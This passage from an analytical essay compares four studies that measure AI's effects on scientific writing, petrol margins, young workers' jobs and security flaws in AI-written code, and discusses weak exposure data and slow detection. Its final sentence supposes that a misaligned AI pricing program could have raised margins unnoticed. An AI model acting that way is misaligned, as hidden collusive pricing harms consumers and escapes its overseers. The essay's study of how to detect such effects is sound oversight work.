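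The fourfold difference may not come entirely from AI. Some of Semgrep's warnings are not real flaws, and people may choose vibe coding for hasty projects or for types of software that produce more warnings. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, found that developers of popular projects use AI mostly for tests, documentation and routine connecting code, and write most of the core logic themselves. A simple comparison of AI-written and human-written code in those projects could therefore make AI look safer than it is.

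Researchers have three main ways to identify AI-written code, and each has a weakness:

- **Signatures in commits.** *LLMVul* (2026) searched 321,000 commits for tags naming an AI tool as co-author and for phrases such as "ai-assisted". It found 7,018, or 2.2%.
- **Comments in the code.** *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found 82,413 files this way, but acknowledges that many developers never label their AI-written code.
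- **Classifiers.** Wang and colleagues combined several detection programs to recognise unlabelled AI code. They tested these on human code from 2008 to 2010, when they could be sure that no language model had written it, and on recent AI code. A classifier could do well on that test partly by recognising old code.

Missing labels also put AI-written commits in the human comparison group. Suppose AI wrote 30% of commits but only 2.2% carry a label. About 28% of the commits counted as human would then be AI-written. If AI-written code had twice as many flaws as human code, the labelled commits would appear to have only 56% more flaws.

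Wang and colleagues also report nearly identical passages of insecure code in unrelated projects, which suggests that the developers used the same models. But people also copy code from the same websites, so the pattern would be stronger evidence of AI use if it were rare before these models existed.

### How the four cases compare

| Case | Effect found | Exposure data | Comparison | Time to detection | Main remaining doubt |
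|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific writing | AI signs in at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts and about 89% of full papers in December 2025 | None, so researchers infer use from the words | Word trends before ChatGPT | 19 months | The exact share, as the baseline ages |
| Petrol prices | Margins up 9% at stations with competitors and 28% in two-station markets | Inferred from sudden changes in pricing | Other stations, including those without competitors | About 3 years | Which stations adopted, and why margins rose |
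| Young workers | Employment 19% lower than if it had kept pace | Ratings of occupations, not records of use | Less exposed occupations and older workers | 33 months | How much of the gap AI caused |
| Code flaws | 78 confirmed flaws, and almost four times as many warnings per line | Signatures, which are often missing | Commits by people working alone | No shift in the total found so far | Unlabelled AI code and different kinds of projects |

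The times are measured from the technology's wide release to the first publication of the research described above. For writing, that publication was *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, June 2024), which put the minimum at 10%. Gray, Liang and other researchers had published estimates using other methods a few months earlier. Part of the delay was not statistical, because Holzwarth and colleagues' monthly estimates rise from early 2023, and a team with the method ready could have noticed the change about a year sooner.

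All the effects in the table are large, partly because researchers could not have found small ones with these methods. For example, the purchasing assistant raises A's orders by 2%, while choosing whether to adjust for education changes the jobs estimate by 9 points. The four cases are therefore not evidence that small effects are rare. Kalla's experiment on covert persuasion was designed to detect a small effect, but its estimate was imprecise even with random assignment.

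As with the purchasing assistant, better exposure records would help more than additional data. The writing and jobs studies already cover millions of abstracts and workers, but researchers still disagree about baselines and causes. In all four cases, researchers lacked a full record of who used AI and when, like the one Waymo has for its driverless miles.

Some of the best evidence came from groups that AI should have affected little or not at all. Petrol stations without competitors did not raise their margins, and employment of experienced workers in exposed occupations did not fall relative to other occupations. The evidence from experienced workers is weaker, because AI may have increased demand for them while reducing it for beginners.

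We can't estimate from these cases how often a misaligned AI affects aggregate outcomes, because none of the researchers was looking for one, and a misaligned pricing program could have produced the same 9%.
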